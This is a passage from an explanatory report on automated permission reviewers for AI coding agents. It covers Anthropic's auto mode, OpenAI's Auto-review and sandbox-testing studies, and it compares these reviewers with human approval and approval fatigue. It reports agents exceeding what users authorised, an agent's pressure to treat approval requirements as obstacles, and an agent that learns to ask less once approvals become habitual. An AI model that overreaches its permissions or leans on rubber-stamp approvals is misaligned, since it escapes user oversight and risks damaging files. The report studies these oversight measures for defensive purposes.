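Vague permissions are much harder to check. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the effects or the level of risk was not. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it let through 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of those that were fine. When file edits that the classifier never reviewed are included, 81.0% of the overreaching actions went through.

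These rates are compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous cases, while Anthropic used actions from ordinary work. Ji and colleagues tested an early version of the classifier in April 2026, but their results fit Anthropic's account of why it fails.

People also find such cases difficult. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether 106 changes made by office agents were authorised. They reached no clear majority on 28 of them, and about a quarter of their ratings were "unsure". Permissions were explicit in the 200 cases that security experts labelled for Jing and colleagues, and those experts agreed unanimously on 186. A checker that can only allow or block an action has to give a definite answer even when people are unsure.

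### Knowing what an action will do

A checker may understand the request and still not know whether the action stays within it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a command that runs whatever cleaning steps a project defines. The same command deletes regenerable temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

Their solution is to run the command in an isolated copy of the project, report its effects to a reviewing model, and then keep or undo the result. They tested this on 102 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the program behind the command was harmful. The report reduced the share of harmless versions that the reviewer blocked from 61.8% to 1.0%, and the share of harmful versions that ended in damage from 17.6% to 7.8%. Asking a model to predict the effects also reduced the damage, but the reviewer still blocked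 61.8% of the harmless versions.

Wu and colleagues also compared their method with auto mode inside Claude Code, using the same OpenAI model as the reviewer for both. On 682 other tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 10.0% with their method. This test doesn't measure Anthropic's own classifier model, and some tasks included planted instructions. The method is limited to effects the system can undo. A mail assistant could try out a bulk deletion on a copy of the inbox, but couldn't take back an email it had sent.

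### OpenAI's version

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar system for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They argue for a separate reviewer because the main agent is optimised to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. Codex works in a *sandbox*, a restricted part of the computer, and the reviewer considers only requests to go outside it. In an illustration based on OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review and the reviewer refused 7. The agent then found a safer way to proceed in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

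| | Anthropic's auto mode | OpenAI's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Does it read the agent's explanations and results? | No | Yes, but not its hidden reasoning |
| Overreach stopped | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases |
| Ordinary actions allowed | 99.6% of 10,000 | 99.1% of reviewed requests |

The error rates come from different kinds of cases, so we can't use them to tell which system is better. The two companies also made opposite choices about whether to include the agent's explanations. Anthropic found that the explanations hurt its classifier, but they may not hurt another model with different instructions.

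OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk actions that the user has sufficiently authorised. This resembles the earlier rule for deciding whether to act or ask.

### Comparison with human approval

The usual alternative to these systems is a person who clicks "approve". People who face many requests stop paying close attention, which is called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything out of habit. They may find a plan easier to judge than a single command, though they can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to permission.

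Most prompts are probably for harmless actions, so the 97% alone doesn't prove that people are careless. To test this, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode stopped 89%. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester approved, and in 6 the reverse happened. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

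Anthropic developed auto mode and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a user whose files were at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study doesn't compare people and the classifier on vague permissions such as "clean up old branches", where the classifier does worst but users know what they meant.

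Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the difference may reflect the kind of work they were doing. Another model judged the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it.

### How much an approval proves

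Going by these figures, an agent can also probably learn little from a past approval. If users approve 97% of the actions they want and 86.4% of those they should stop, they are only 1.12 times as likely to approve a wanted action as an unwanted one. Starting from even odds, an approval raises the probability that the user wanted the action to 53%. A refusal is much stronger evidence, lowering it to 18%. After 50 prompts, when people approve about 95% of dangerous commands, an approval is almost no evidence that the user wanted the action. This is a rough illustration, because the two rates come from different groups of people and many unwanted actions are not dangerous.

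Some agents nevertheless treat approvals as evidence of what they may do. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent that asks less often about a kind of action after the developer has approved similar ones, and more often after refusals. In tests, the agent inferred from an approval rate of at least 90% that the developer wanted fewer questions. The average Claude Code user has an approval rate of 97%, possibly out of habit, and would pass that threshold. The agent also records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which could help it tell considered approvals from automatic ones. Shukla and colleagues tested it on invented approval histories, so the results don't show how well it works with real developers.

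Approvals are much narrower in Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a user can overrule a refusal, but the approval covers only one retry of that exact action, not similar actions later. The reviewer checks the retry and can refuse again. An agent that treated every approval this way would rarely exceed what the user had approved, but a user who wanted 800 promotions archived would have to approve each one separately.
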